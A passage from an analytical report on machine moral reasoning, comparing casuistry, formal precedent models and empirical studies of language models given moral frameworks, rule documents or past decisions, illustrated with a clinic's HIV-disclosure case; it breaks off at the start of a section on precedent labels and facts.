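In 1963 the physician Chester Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, debilitated patients to test a hypothesis in immunology. Arras notes that Southam had government funding and the support of his profession, and that leading journalists ridiculed his critics. People at the time were shocked when the New York State Board of Regents disciplined him. Arras uses the case to show that morality changes, but it also illustrates his worry that casuistry depends on convention. A casuist who consulted respectable medical practice in 1963 would have found little reason to think the patients' wishes mattered. If the people who decided past cases were prejudiced, a casuist who reasons from those cases may only refine their prejudices.

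The reply is that a tradition usually contains material for criticising it. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld a law against homosexual acts. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, drawing on the Court's earlier decisions about contraception, abortion and pornography in the home, and the Court adopted his conclusion 17 years later. Arras also observes that people with excellent principles have been just as blind to injustice. For centuries, philosophers professed equal respect while excluding women from it.

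These replies show that casuistry need not be conservative and that principles do not always prevent prejudice. They are less reassuring about an agent that reasons from a small file of decisions. Blackmun could draw on a large and varied body of law, and he also relied on a principle of individual liberty. A clinic's file may record only what its staff decided and leave out the people who objected.

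Precedents can also distract from consequences. In 1996 a US appeals court extended earlier decisions on contraception, abortion and the refusal of treatment to cover assisted suicide. Its judge declined to consider whether legalisation might lead to abuse because he saw that as a question for legislators. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, similarly objects to how precedents are used in disputes over who owns underground oil and gas. He thinks judges should consult petroleum engineers and economists instead of old cases about rabbits.

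The clinic needs evidence about how many people would avoid HIV tests if they heard that it tells spouses the results. A comparison with tuberculosis cannot provide that evidence, which could reasonably change the clinic's policy even if the tuberculosis case is otherwise a good match.

### Like cases, unlike verdicts

Casuists usually compare an unclear case with a clear one. But sometimes people have definite verdicts on two cases and cannot explain why the verdicts differ. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call resolving such conflicts "moral consistency reasoning".

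Their main example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter in the Second World War who collapsed snow-blind at a family's door while fleeing the Germans. As Campbell tells the story, the mother wanted to hand him over, because the Germans would kill her family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The idea of that family surrendering Marius repelled her. She could see no relevant difference between the two cases, and decided to help Baalsrud.

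Campbell and Kumar do not mean that her verdicts contradicted each other logically, since they concerned different people. Two verdicts on similar cases are inconsistent in their sense if they would lead to incompatible actions were the cases one and the same. Peter Singer's well-known argument about famine illustrates how people can resolve such an inconsistency:

1. They react quickly to each case. Most people think that they must save a child from drowning in a pond even if it ruins their clothes, but that they need not give the same amount of money to save a starving child abroad.
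2. They notice that the cases are similar and look for a difference that might justify the verdicts, such as distance.
3. They check whether the difference matters. If distance alone seems irrelevant, they feel the inconsistency and want to remove it.
4. They either give up the less tenable verdict or propose another difference, such as that many other people could help the starving child.
5. They test the new difference on a modified case. Singer adds bystanders who do nothing to the scene at the pond, and argues that this does not reduce anyone's duty to save the child.

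The procedure would catch the mistake of an agent that forwards the wife's message when her husband has HIV but tells her that nothing needs to change when he has syphilis. Syphilis, unlike HIV, can be cured, but this does not justify the false reassurance, because a cure helps only people who know they need it and untreated syphilis can cause serious harm. The agent should change its verdict on syphilis.

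Consistency alone would not have required that change. The agent could also have become consistent by giving false reassurance in both cases, just as Marius's mother could have replied that a family in Oslo should surrender him too. We reject these solutions because we are more confident of one verdict than the other, and that confidence may be misplaced.

The procedure also needs a pair of similar cases, and many hard choices do not involve one. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Both actions seemed right and he could not do both, but he had not judged similar cases differently. To decide, he would have had to weigh his obligations to his mother against those to his country, and consistency reasoning provides no way to do that.

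### When a precedent forces a decision

Courts must treat like cases alike more strictly than casuists do, and researchers in AI and law have expressed this requirement mathematically. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) traces this work to HYPO, a 1980s program that compared trade secret cases. Researchers in this tradition describe each case by its factors, the features that count for or against an outcome. The philosopher John Horty used factors to define when a precedent forces the decision in a new case.

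Let P be the set of factors for the outcome that the court chose in the precedent, and C the set of factors against it. Let P′ and C′ be the corresponding sets in the new case. In Horty's result model, the court must reach the same outcome if P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C, meaning that the new case has every factor that supported the outcome in the precedent and no new factor against it. The argument for that outcome is then at least as strong as it was in the precedent.

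Horty's reason model takes into account the reasons that judges usually give for their decisions. The reason R is the part of P that the first judge considered sufficient for the outcome. Her decision implies that R outweighs C, and so outweighs any part of C. If R is present in a later case and the judge decides the other way for a reason R′, his decision implies that R′ outweighs R. This contradicts the precedent if all the factors in R′ are also in C. He can therefore decide the other way only by including in R′ a factor that is not in C, which lawyers call distinguishing the precedent.

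The reason model can bind later judges in more cases than the result model does, because a new case only has to contain R, which may be much smaller than P.

One example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a decision about medical confidentiality. A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him briefly and released him, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

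The table shows a simplified precedent, modelled on *Tarasoff*, whose outcome is a warning. It also shows the clinic's case when the wife's message arrives and again after her husband has refused to tell her and she has declined a test.

| Factor | Counts | Precedent | Message arrives | Alternatives have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to another person | for warning | yes | yes | yes |
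| The person at risk is identifiable | for warning | yes | yes | yes |
| The patient has threatened her | for warning | yes | no | no |
| The clinician learned of the danger in confidence | against | yes | yes | yes |
| Warnings may deter others from seeking care | against | yes | yes | yes |
| An untried way to protect her keeps the secret | against | no | yes | no |

The husband has not threatened his wife, so P is not contained in P′, and the result model does not require a warning at either moment.

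Now suppose the court's reason consisted of the first two factors, the serious danger and the identifiable victim. Both are present at the clinic. Once the alternatives have failed, the only factors against a warning are confidentiality and the risk of deterring others. The court decided that its reason outweighed both, so under the reason model, the clinic must warn the wife.

When her message first arrives, the clinic can distinguish the precedent because there is still an untried way to protect her without revealing the diagnosis, a factor that was absent from the court's case. The clinic may therefore keep the diagnosis secret for now, though an immediate warning would also be consistent with the precedent.

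The precedent settles the conflict because a court has already made the comparison. Beauchamp and Childress's conditions on balancing left the conflict open once the alternatives had failed.

### Who chooses the factors?

The verdict depends heavily on how someone describes the precedent. The court in *Tarasoff* wrote about a danger of violence. If the first factor were "serious danger of violence" instead of "serious danger", the clinic's case would lack it and the precedent would not force a verdict. American lawyers have long disputed whether the duty to warn extends to infections such as HIV. Someone could also add "doctors can treat the disease" as a factor against warning, which would let the clinic distinguish the precedent even after the alternatives had failed. Horty's definitions do not determine which description is right, so Arras's problem of relevance remains, but the formal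 version makes the choice of description visible to anyone who wants to dispute it.

The standard model also assumes that each factor always counts in the same direction, which particularists such as Dancy deny. Rotolo and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving each case its own set of rules, which a program uses to work out what the facts support. This makes the reasoning within each case more explicit, but someone has to write the rules.

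Their system also drops the assumption that past decisions are consistent with each other. It looks for the past cases most similar to the new one, measuring similarity by how many factual and normative conclusions the two sets of facts share. If equally similar cases conflict, one prevails only if it has higher priority, perhaps because a higher court decided it. Otherwise the new case remains undecided. If the pregnancy and tuberculosis decisions were equally similar to the wife's case, the clinic would get no verdict, because its own staff made both and neither has priority. Counting conclusions also gives trivial ones the same weight as important ones.

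An early program called SIROCCO, which the computer scientist Bruce McLaren described in 2003, applied case comparison to professional ethics. It used decisions by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. When a user entered a new case, the program retrieved earlier cases and sections of the society's code that might be relevant, but it did not give a verdict.

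McLaren tested SIROCCO by comparing the material it retrieved with what the board had cited in the same cases. SIROCCO matched the board's citations better than full-text search programs did, whether he counted only exact matches or also accepted closely related cases and sections. The test measured agreement with the board, so it does not show whether the board had cited the right precedents. SIROCCO also could not read ordinary case descriptions. People first had to rewrite each case as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary, and in doing so they made many of the decisions about which facts mattered.

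## Giving a model a moral framework in its instructions

Unlike SIROCCO, a language model can read a case in ordinary prose, and a developer can put the framework in the prompt, also in ordinary prose. This is the easiest way to make a model reason from principles, because it needs no training.

### What goes into the prompt

A typical framework prompt names a theory or a set of values, lists its considerations, and tells the model to work through them before giving a verdict. For the clinic's message desk, a developer might describe each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles in a sentence and tell the agent to write down what each one implies for the husband and for his wife before deciding what to do.

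The model writes its answer one token at a time, with no separate procedure for deriving the verdict, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. If the prompt mentions autonomy, the chain of thought is more likely to discuss the husband's request, and a long discussion of that request makes some verdicts more likely. A framework can change the verdict in this way, or it can change only the wording of the reasons.

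The idea is a few years old. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked in *Rethinking Machine Ethics* whether language models could reason "through the lens of moral theories". Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, compared four kinds of prompt on 12 open models:

- Verdict only. The model answers at once.
- Reasoning first. The model reasons in whatever way it likes, then answers.
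- Values and a theory. The model plays someone who holds the ten values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, security and tradition, and gives a verdict. It then plays a believer in care ethics, which stresses empathy and responsibility within relationships, and checks whether the verdict still stands.
- First principles. The model breaks the situation into fundamental truths, examines how they bear on the value at stake, and draws a conclusion.

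### Do framework prompts raise accuracy?

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference verdict, averaged over the 12 models. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (does a value support or oppose an action?) | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
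| UniMoral (which of two options in a dilemma?) | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT (cases such as cutting in line) | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS (questions about duties) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

In a regression that controlled for differences between models and datasets, asking models to reason first raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with asking only for a verdict. Prompting with values and care ethics raised it by 3.7 points, and prompting with first principles raised it by 7.3. The values and care ethics therefore added almost nothing to the gain from plain reasoning. On the ETHICS questions, eight of the 12 models scored lower with them than with plain reasoning, perhaps because care ethics draws attention away from the duties that those questions are about.

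The most successful prompt is a procedure for thinking a problem through and contains no moral theory. Its success is therefore little evidence that telling a model to be a utilitarian or a care ethicist improves its verdicts.

Chakraborty and colleagues picked Schwartz's values and care ethics after testing all 32 pairings of four value systems and eight theories on two of the models. The winning pair scored 62.7%, and the runner-up, which combined a different list of values with deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), scored 62.3%. This difference is negligible, since each pair's scores typically varied by six or seven points across models and datasets. They also chose the pair using the same four datasets as the final comparison, which slightly inflates its score. The same bias applies to first principles, which they picked from six reasoning strategies using those datasets.

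The printed version of the first-principles prompt has a slot for the correct answer, although the paper describes tests in which the models had to work out the answer themselves. This is probably a copying mistake, since models given the answer should have scored far above the reported 54 to 79%.

Chakraborty and colleagues write in one place that smaller models benefit most and in another that larger ones do, but the gains they report hardly differ by model size. First principles added 7.4 points on average for small models, 7.0 for mid-sized ones and 6.6 for large ones, and values with care ethics added between 3.5 and 3.8 points in every group. All 12 models are well behind current ones. Many current models reason before they answer without being told to, so they may gain less from a prompt that tells them to think.

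### What counts as a right answer

A better score means a closer match to the reference verdicts, so the source of those verdicts matters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first systematic studies treated machine morality as a prediction problem, in which a model succeeds if it reproduces people's judgments. Delphi, an early system, drew criticism because its data came from a narrow range of people and because its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment as well as a summary of that data.

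The labels in the 12-model study come from different sources. GPT-4 wrote the labels for Value Kaleidoscope, and people checked them. The Value Kaleidoscope questions are about what a particular value implies, and some have no obvious answer. One is whether autonomy supports or opposes pulling a lever to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of a group. The label is "oppose", but a philosopher could defend either answer or reply that autonomy has little to do with it.

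UniMoral's labels record what people chose. In one dilemma that Chakraborty and colleagues print, a doctor has one organ and two patients, a young child with a high chance of survival and a renowned scientist. The answer labeled correct is to give the organ to the scientist. The example includes a self-description by an annotator, a retired person in poor health who often reflects on the importance of knowledge. A model that chose the child would be marked wrong, but few people would conclude that it had reasoned badly.

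Some of the gain may also come from offsetting a model's bias toward one answer. The smallest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, answered "support" too often on Value Kaleidoscope. The first-principles prompt made it better at recognising cases labelled "oppose" but worse at recognising those labelled "support". A prompt that just made the model more critical might have had a similar effect.

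A closer match is some evidence of better reasoning when a question has a clear answer. It is much weaker evidence for contested dilemmas, where a developer would most want a framework. Chakraborty and colleagues also warn that structured prompts can lead a model to apply principles too rigidly, which matters when a rule has a justified exception.

### Measuring consistency

A developer might also want a framework because it could make verdicts more uniform. Testing this requires different measures from testing whether a framework makes verdicts right more often.

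The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's verdict changes when something about the test changes. If the clinic tests its agent on 20 messages and then on a reworded copy of each, and the verdict changes for three, the flip rate is 3/20, or 15%.

Researchers often measure agreement between several models with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. It is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed rate of disagreement and Dₑ is the rate expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when the models agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

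Suppose two agents judge ten messages. They agree on 80% of them, both choosing "forward" for eight and disagreeing about the other two. Because 18 of their 20 verdicts are "forward", two verdicts drawn at random would differ only 2 × 18 × 2/(20 × 19) = 19% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.19, or about −0.06, which is no better than chance. If they instead both chose "forward" for four messages and "reply" for another four, and disagreed about the other two, they would still agree 80% of the time. But two verdicts drawn at random would differ 53% of the time, so alpha would be 0.62.

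### Does thinking make verdicts more uniform?

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 scenarios that ranged from trolley problems to gene editing. Each model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which it reasons at more length before it answers. Madur asked for each verdict three times in each mode and took the majority. The model also had to say which moral framework it had used, choosing from six options, but the prompt did not give it one to follow.

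Thinking hardly changed how much the models agreed with each other. Alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. The flip rate between modes was 1% for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen.

The framework a model named changed in 9 to 19% of scenarios, more often than its verdict did. Some of this is probably noise, since models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, and they sometimes named a different framework when asked the same question again in the same mode. Still, the link between framework and verdict looks weak. Gemini labeled about 59% of its answers utilitarian and GPT-5.5 most often labeled its answers deontological, yet the models agreed about most cases. Jonsen and Toulmin describe a similar pattern among the National Commission's members, who largely agreed about cases while citing different principles.

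Madur also looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed in instant mode. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23. The confidence interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the rise may not be real. Some improvement would also be expected even if thinking had no effect, because if you select the cases with the most disagreement and measure again, some of the disagreement will disappear by chance. Conversely, in four of the 79 scenarios on which the models had been unanimous, one model disagreed with the rest after thinking.

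The result for fairness is more encouraging but rests on very few cases. Madur wrote three versions of each of ten scenarios, changing a detail such as a person's nationality or age. In instant mode, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten scenarios, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two each. With thinking, each of these three models was inconsistent on only one. Claude and Gemini were each inconsistent on one scenario in both modes.

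The amount of "thinking" also varied widely between models. Qwen averaged 2,639 tokens of reasoning per answer (a token is a word or part of a word), while Claude averaged 33, which is a sentence or two. Claude's verdicts may have been stable partly because it did so little extra thinking.

Each of the five models gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, and Madur concludes that they are much more robust to wording than older models. They may be, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's much larger test, small edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, a rate that would produce about one flip in ten pairs. That test also included edits meant to push the verdict towards blaming or excusing the narrator, and these flipped roughly a tenth of verdicts, so a model that is consistent when a story is rephrased can still change its verdict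 in response to a well-chosen detail.

Madur's scenarios have no reference verdicts, so the study provides evidence only about agreement. Many of the scenarios are also famous, so five models that agree about diverting the trolley may all have learned the usual answer from the same textbooks.

### Similar reasons, different verdicts

Models can also reach different verdicts while using the same framework. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral questions to 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored the answers with weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy that equals 1 for a perfect match. On UniMoral, where speakers of each language supplied the reference verdicts, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

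On a Chinese dataset labeled by Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian and slightly better in English than in Chinese, so English speakers' verdicts do not explain the whole pattern.

The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning of their best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, and utilitarianism was the most common framework in every language except Hindi, where deontology was. An expert who checked 40 of the explanations mostly agreed with the classification. Favoring the same framework evidently did not lead to the same verdicts, which fits the old complaint that moral theories are too general to settle particular decisions.

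The gaps between languages are hard to interpret because people annotated the UniMoral dilemmas separately in each language, so some sets may be harder than others. Guessing between two options would score around 0.5, so the score of 0.32 in Hindi suggests that the models often failed to do the task at all. The models are small, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. But a framework that works in English may not work in Hindi, so a clinic whose patients write in several languages should test its agent in each of them.

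### Choosing the framework can mean choosing the verdict

In these language tests, nobody told the models which theory to use. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem. They told the models that they were ethics experts guided by one of nine outlooks, and also tested a version of the prompt with no outlook. The table gives the share of answers in which the models pulled the lever and the share in which the explanation contradicted the answer.

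| Outlook in the prompt | Pulled the lever | Explanation contradicted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Rewriting the principles changed the models' verdicts, so by the test given at the start of this report, the models were reasoning from the framework to a considerable extent. When choosing between a best friend and five strangers, they saved the friend in 81% of answers when the framework was family loyalty and 13% when it was fairness. Developers want this responsiveness if the framework is the right one, but it also means that whoever writes the prompt can largely decide the outcome by choosing the framework.

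Deontology is an exception, because it barely changed how often the models pulled the lever. It also produced the most contradictions. Ding and colleagues describe models that cited a rule against harming innocent people and then pulled the lever.

The paper also compares the models' answers with more than 100 million public votes on the same dilemmas. Relative to using no framework, fairness brought the answers slightly closer to the public's, and utilitarianism took them slightly further away. Without a framework, even the best models matched the majority in only 59% of dilemmas. I would not put much weight on these comparisons, because the paper's figures conflict in places. For example, the share of the public who favour sacrificing themselves to save five people is 82% in the text but 38% in the table of votes. The dilemmas are also deliberately absurd, and newer models have replaced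 all 14 that the paper tested.

### Very detailed rules

A trolley prompt that names an outlook leaves nearly everything to the model's interpretation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a long rule document for each kind of harm. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco on systems that detect harmful conversations, call these documents constitutions, though each covers only one kind of harm and not a model's general behavior.

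Berlin and Swanda's document on harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document states what each element includes and excludes, and gives worked examples and rulings on difficult cases. To improve it, Berlin and Swanda give it to models from different companies and look for conversations that the models label differently. An AI system traces each disagreement to an unclear passage and drafts a correction, which a person accepts or rejects. This procedure partly automates Richardson's specification, using disagreement between models to find where the norm is still too vague.

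In tests on real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in 24.1 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.0 when given the full document. For hate speech, where a short definition already worked well, disagreements fell from 2.7 to 0.4 per 1,000. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed with Claude about harassment in 5.9 of every 1,000. It tended to react to harmful keywords and ignore the exclusions that followed.

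This is the best evidence in this section that a framework makes verdicts more uniform, but the fall in disagreement is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the figures aren't corrected for chance. Under the harassment document, models should flag a conversation only when every element is unambiguously present. Two models that each flag 5 conversations in 1,000 can disagree about at most 10, so a stricter definition can reduce disagreement just by making both models flag fewer conversations.

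Berlin and Swanda also compared models with people who had read the same documents, using 392 test conversations. Three people were not unanimous about non-violent crime in 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models. The gap was much smaller for hate speech (2.3% against 1.4%) and harassment (4.3% against 3.8%). Much of the gap for crime may come from about 100 conversations with requests such as how to download a copyrighted film for free. The document lists piracy as a crime, and the models followed it, but three of the four annotators followed their intuitions and did not flag these requests.

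Even detailed instructions required judgment to apply. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the remaining disagreements between the strongest models and found that most were ambiguous cases in which each model cited a different provision of the same document. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules, because the documents also contain worked examples and nobody tested the two separately.

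Uniform verdicts can still be wrong. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and verdicts based on it missed 65% of the test conversations that counted as harassment. Of the 26 missed conversations, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians and six involved generic targets, such as a request to "bully a child". All four annotators had flagged those 23. Several rounds of corrections reduced the share missed to 48%.

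Looking for disagreement is a good way to find vague rules, but it cannot find clear rules that are mistaken. Suppose the clinic's policy forbade the agent to let one patient's diagnosis affect how it responds to another patient's message. Every model would probably read this the same way and send the wife a routine reply. The clinic would see perfect agreement even though she would not get a test.

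## Giving a model past decisions to follow

A written policy can be wrong about a case or not cover it, but the people who apply the policy usually record their decisions. A developer can put some of those decisions in the prompt as precedents for the model to compare with a new case. There may be thousands of past decisions, so a program first has to retrieve the few that seem relevant.

### Case law grounding

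Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned this idea into a procedure with three steps:

1. A program retrieves the k past cases whose text is most similar to the new case, using the cosine similarity of their vectors.
2. The model looks at each retrieved case separately, together with its recorded decision, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant".
3. A program takes the most common decision among the relevant cases. If two decisions tie, it picks the one that belongs to the case closest to the new one.

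Let yᵢ be the label of retrieved case i, and let sᵢ be 1 if the model marks that case as relevant and 0 otherwise. The verdict is the most common label among the cases marked relevant. Formally, it is the y that maximizes Σ sᵢ·[yᵢ = y], where the bracket is 1 if yᵢ = y and 0 otherwise. The model only chooses which precedents count. Chen and Zhang call such precedents binding because the verdict has to follow from their labels.

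Suppose the clinic's agent retrieves the five past messages most similar to the wife's. Four ask about check-ups, and staff answered them directly. The fifth came from a man whose flatmate had hepatitis, and staff forwarded it to a clinician. If the model marks all five as relevant, the agent answers the wife directly, because four of the five cases were handled that way. If it marks only the hepatitis case, the agent forwards her message. If it marks none, the procedure uses the label of the most similar case, which is probably a direct answer.

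The procedure in the example differs from how courts use precedent in two ways. In Horty's models, a single precedent can settle a case, while here four loose analogies outweigh one good one. The procedure also returns a verdict when the model finds no applicable precedent. An agent that finds none should hand the case to a person, and Rotolo and colleagues' system can at least leave the case undecided.

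The procedure also does little to solve Arras's problem of relevance. The prompt for the moderation task described below defines a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", but does not specify which similarities matter.

### Precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang compared their procedure with written rules on two tasks. In the moderation task, the model decided whether to keep or remove a comment from one of three Reddit communities, and the reference verdict was the moderators' actual decision. In the toxicity task, it rated social media posts from 1 to 5, and the reference was the average rating from one of two groups of people, rounded to a whole number. The first group had seen toxic posts online but had never been a target of them, and the second had also been a target.

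The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023. With rules, it received the community's published guidelines or, for toxicity, a list of criteria adapted from the instructions the original raters followed. With precedents, it received the 15 most similar past cases and no rules. Chen and Zhang also recruited 95 people, most of them members of the groups in question, to do the same tasks with the same materials. The table shows how much more accurate the verdicts were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

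| Group | Task | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo | Gain for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen toxic posts, never a target | Toxicity | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Seen toxic posts and been a target | Toxicity | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| r/Coronavirus | Moderation | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| r/Games | Moderation | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Moderation | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |

The r/AmItheAsshole task here is about which comments the forum's moderators remove, and not about who was at fault in the stories.

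These samples were small, with only ten comments from r/Coronavirus judged by people, for example. Chen and Zhang then ran the model alone on a larger set of cases, including a third toxicity group for which they had found no human participants. Precedents beat rules in every group. The gain in r/AmItheAsshole was now significant, at 13.3 points, and the gain in r/Games held up at 30.0, but the gain in r/Coronavirus shrank to 9.2.

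The large gain in r/Games is probably partly due to the model's age. That community has 27 rules with detailed descriptions, compared with about ten in the other two, and GPT-4 Turbo applied them much less accurately than people did. The recent models in Berlin and Swanda's study applied rule documents of more than 300 lines with little disagreement, so a current model would probably apply the r/Games rules better, and precedents would help less.

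### What the labels carry

The two conditions differed not only in whether the model received cases or principles, but also in how much it learned about the people it had to imitate. The precedents came from the same dataset as the test cases and were labeled by the same moderators or the same kind of raters. The rules contained no comparable information, so the result doesn't establish that cases guide a model better than principles do.

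In the toxicity task, both groups got the same written criteria, which say that 1 means not toxic at all and 5 means extremely toxic. If one group gives most rude jokes a 2 and the other gives them a 3, a model couldn't learn that from the criteria, but it could from 15 rated jokes. Moderators may also enforce their published guidelines loosely, and then a model that applies the guidelines as written gets the case wrong.

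Using a community's labels is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce its decisions. The fair comparison is a nearest-neighbour vote, which takes the most common label among the k closest cases without asking a model which of them are relevant. This is the same procedure with every sᵢ set to 1. Only an improvement on this vote would be evidence that the model's judgment about analogies contributes anything. Chen and Zhang plot the vote as a reference line in their charts, but they test their procedure only against rules.

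Their human experiment suggests that much of the benefit of precedents came from their labels. After marking the relevant precedents, each participant also gave her own verdict, which did not have to follow from them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than the verdicts of people who had used rules. The participants had read the same 15 cases either way. Counting the labels of the cases they picked raised accuracy.

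In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Free verdicts beat rules by 20.0 points, while binding precedents gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that some comments are long and detailed, so the program picks up accidental similarities, and that even a relevant case can have a label that is wrong for the new case. This is slight evidence that binding precedents work best when cases are simple. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo because they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt, which would not be an obstacle now.

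They also varied the number of retrieved cases between 1 and 15. In most groups accuracy stopped rising somewhere between three and ten cases, but it was erratic with only one or three. A developer cannot easily find the best number for a new task, because that requires a set of cases with known correct verdicts.

Retrieved text can help even when it does not contain the labels of similar cases. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked seven models to predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide freedom of assembly cases. Some versions of the test included passages on legal doctrine retrieved from the Court's guide to that right. Retrieval brought the predicted outcomes and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. Copying the most common outcome among similar cases cannot explain this improvement, since the guide explains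 the law instead of listing such cases with their outcomes. The result is preliminary because there were only 13 test cases, and the newer models may have seen the Court's decisions in training.

### Adding precedents to the rules

The effect of precedents is easier to isolate when a model gets the rules in both conditions and precedents in only one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) made this comparison in October 2026 with two models, Jev and Laya. Unlike chat models, they read ordinary text but return only a choice from a list, a probability or a score, with no written reasoning, so the results are indirect evidence about language model agents.

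In each test, the model had to name the rule that a comment or post broke, or answer that it broke none. The list of possible answers stayed the same, and the precedents were the five most similar past cases. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
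| Reddit, full test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents clearly helped Jev. In the six large communities, it identified the broken rule in 62.3% of violations, up from 37.1% without them. It cleared innocent comments about as often as before, so it had become better at recognizing violations and was not just flagging more comments. Its absolute scores are less impressive. Half of the Reddit comments break no rule, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. On the full test set, Jev scored slightly below that with rules alone and slightly above it with precedents added.

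Mazzoni and Failla also tested the reverse, adding the text of the rules to the precedents. In this test, the only possible answers were the rules that the retrieved cases had broken and "no rules broken". Jev already had the names of the rules, and adding their text didn't improve its score. The score fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.1% in the large communities, from 58.3% to 58.2% on the full Reddit set, and from 50.9% to 50.8% on the Facebook policy.

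Jev still scored 52.5% when Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of Facebook's policies with arbitrary codes. A model that sees only codes has to choose between them by comparing the new post with the examples, much as a nearest-neighbour vote does. The main results do not include such a vote, so it is unclear how much Jev improves on one.

A shorter list of answers can also make precedents look better than they are. Jev scored 58.3% on the full Reddit set with precedents alone, which was higher than its score with every rule available. But it found the broken rule in only 26.5% of violations, partly because that rule was often missing from the list. It made up for this by clearing 90.0% of the innocent comments. A clinic that judged its agent by overall accuracy could easily miss such poor performance on violations.

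Laya gained much less, and on some tasks precedents made it worse. Mazzoni and Failla had both models score tweets for offensiveness and measured the probability that a randomly chosen offensive tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. Five labelled examples raised this probability from 0.789 to 0.816 for Jev and lowered it from 0.800 to 0.702 for Laya, which began calling far more tweets offensive. Both models improved on a set of posts from the social network Bluesky. Developers therefore have to test whether precedents help with their particular model and task.

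### Separating labels from facts

A precedent contains facts and a label, and either could change a model's verdict. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues separated the effects of facts and labels in an experiment with current chat models.

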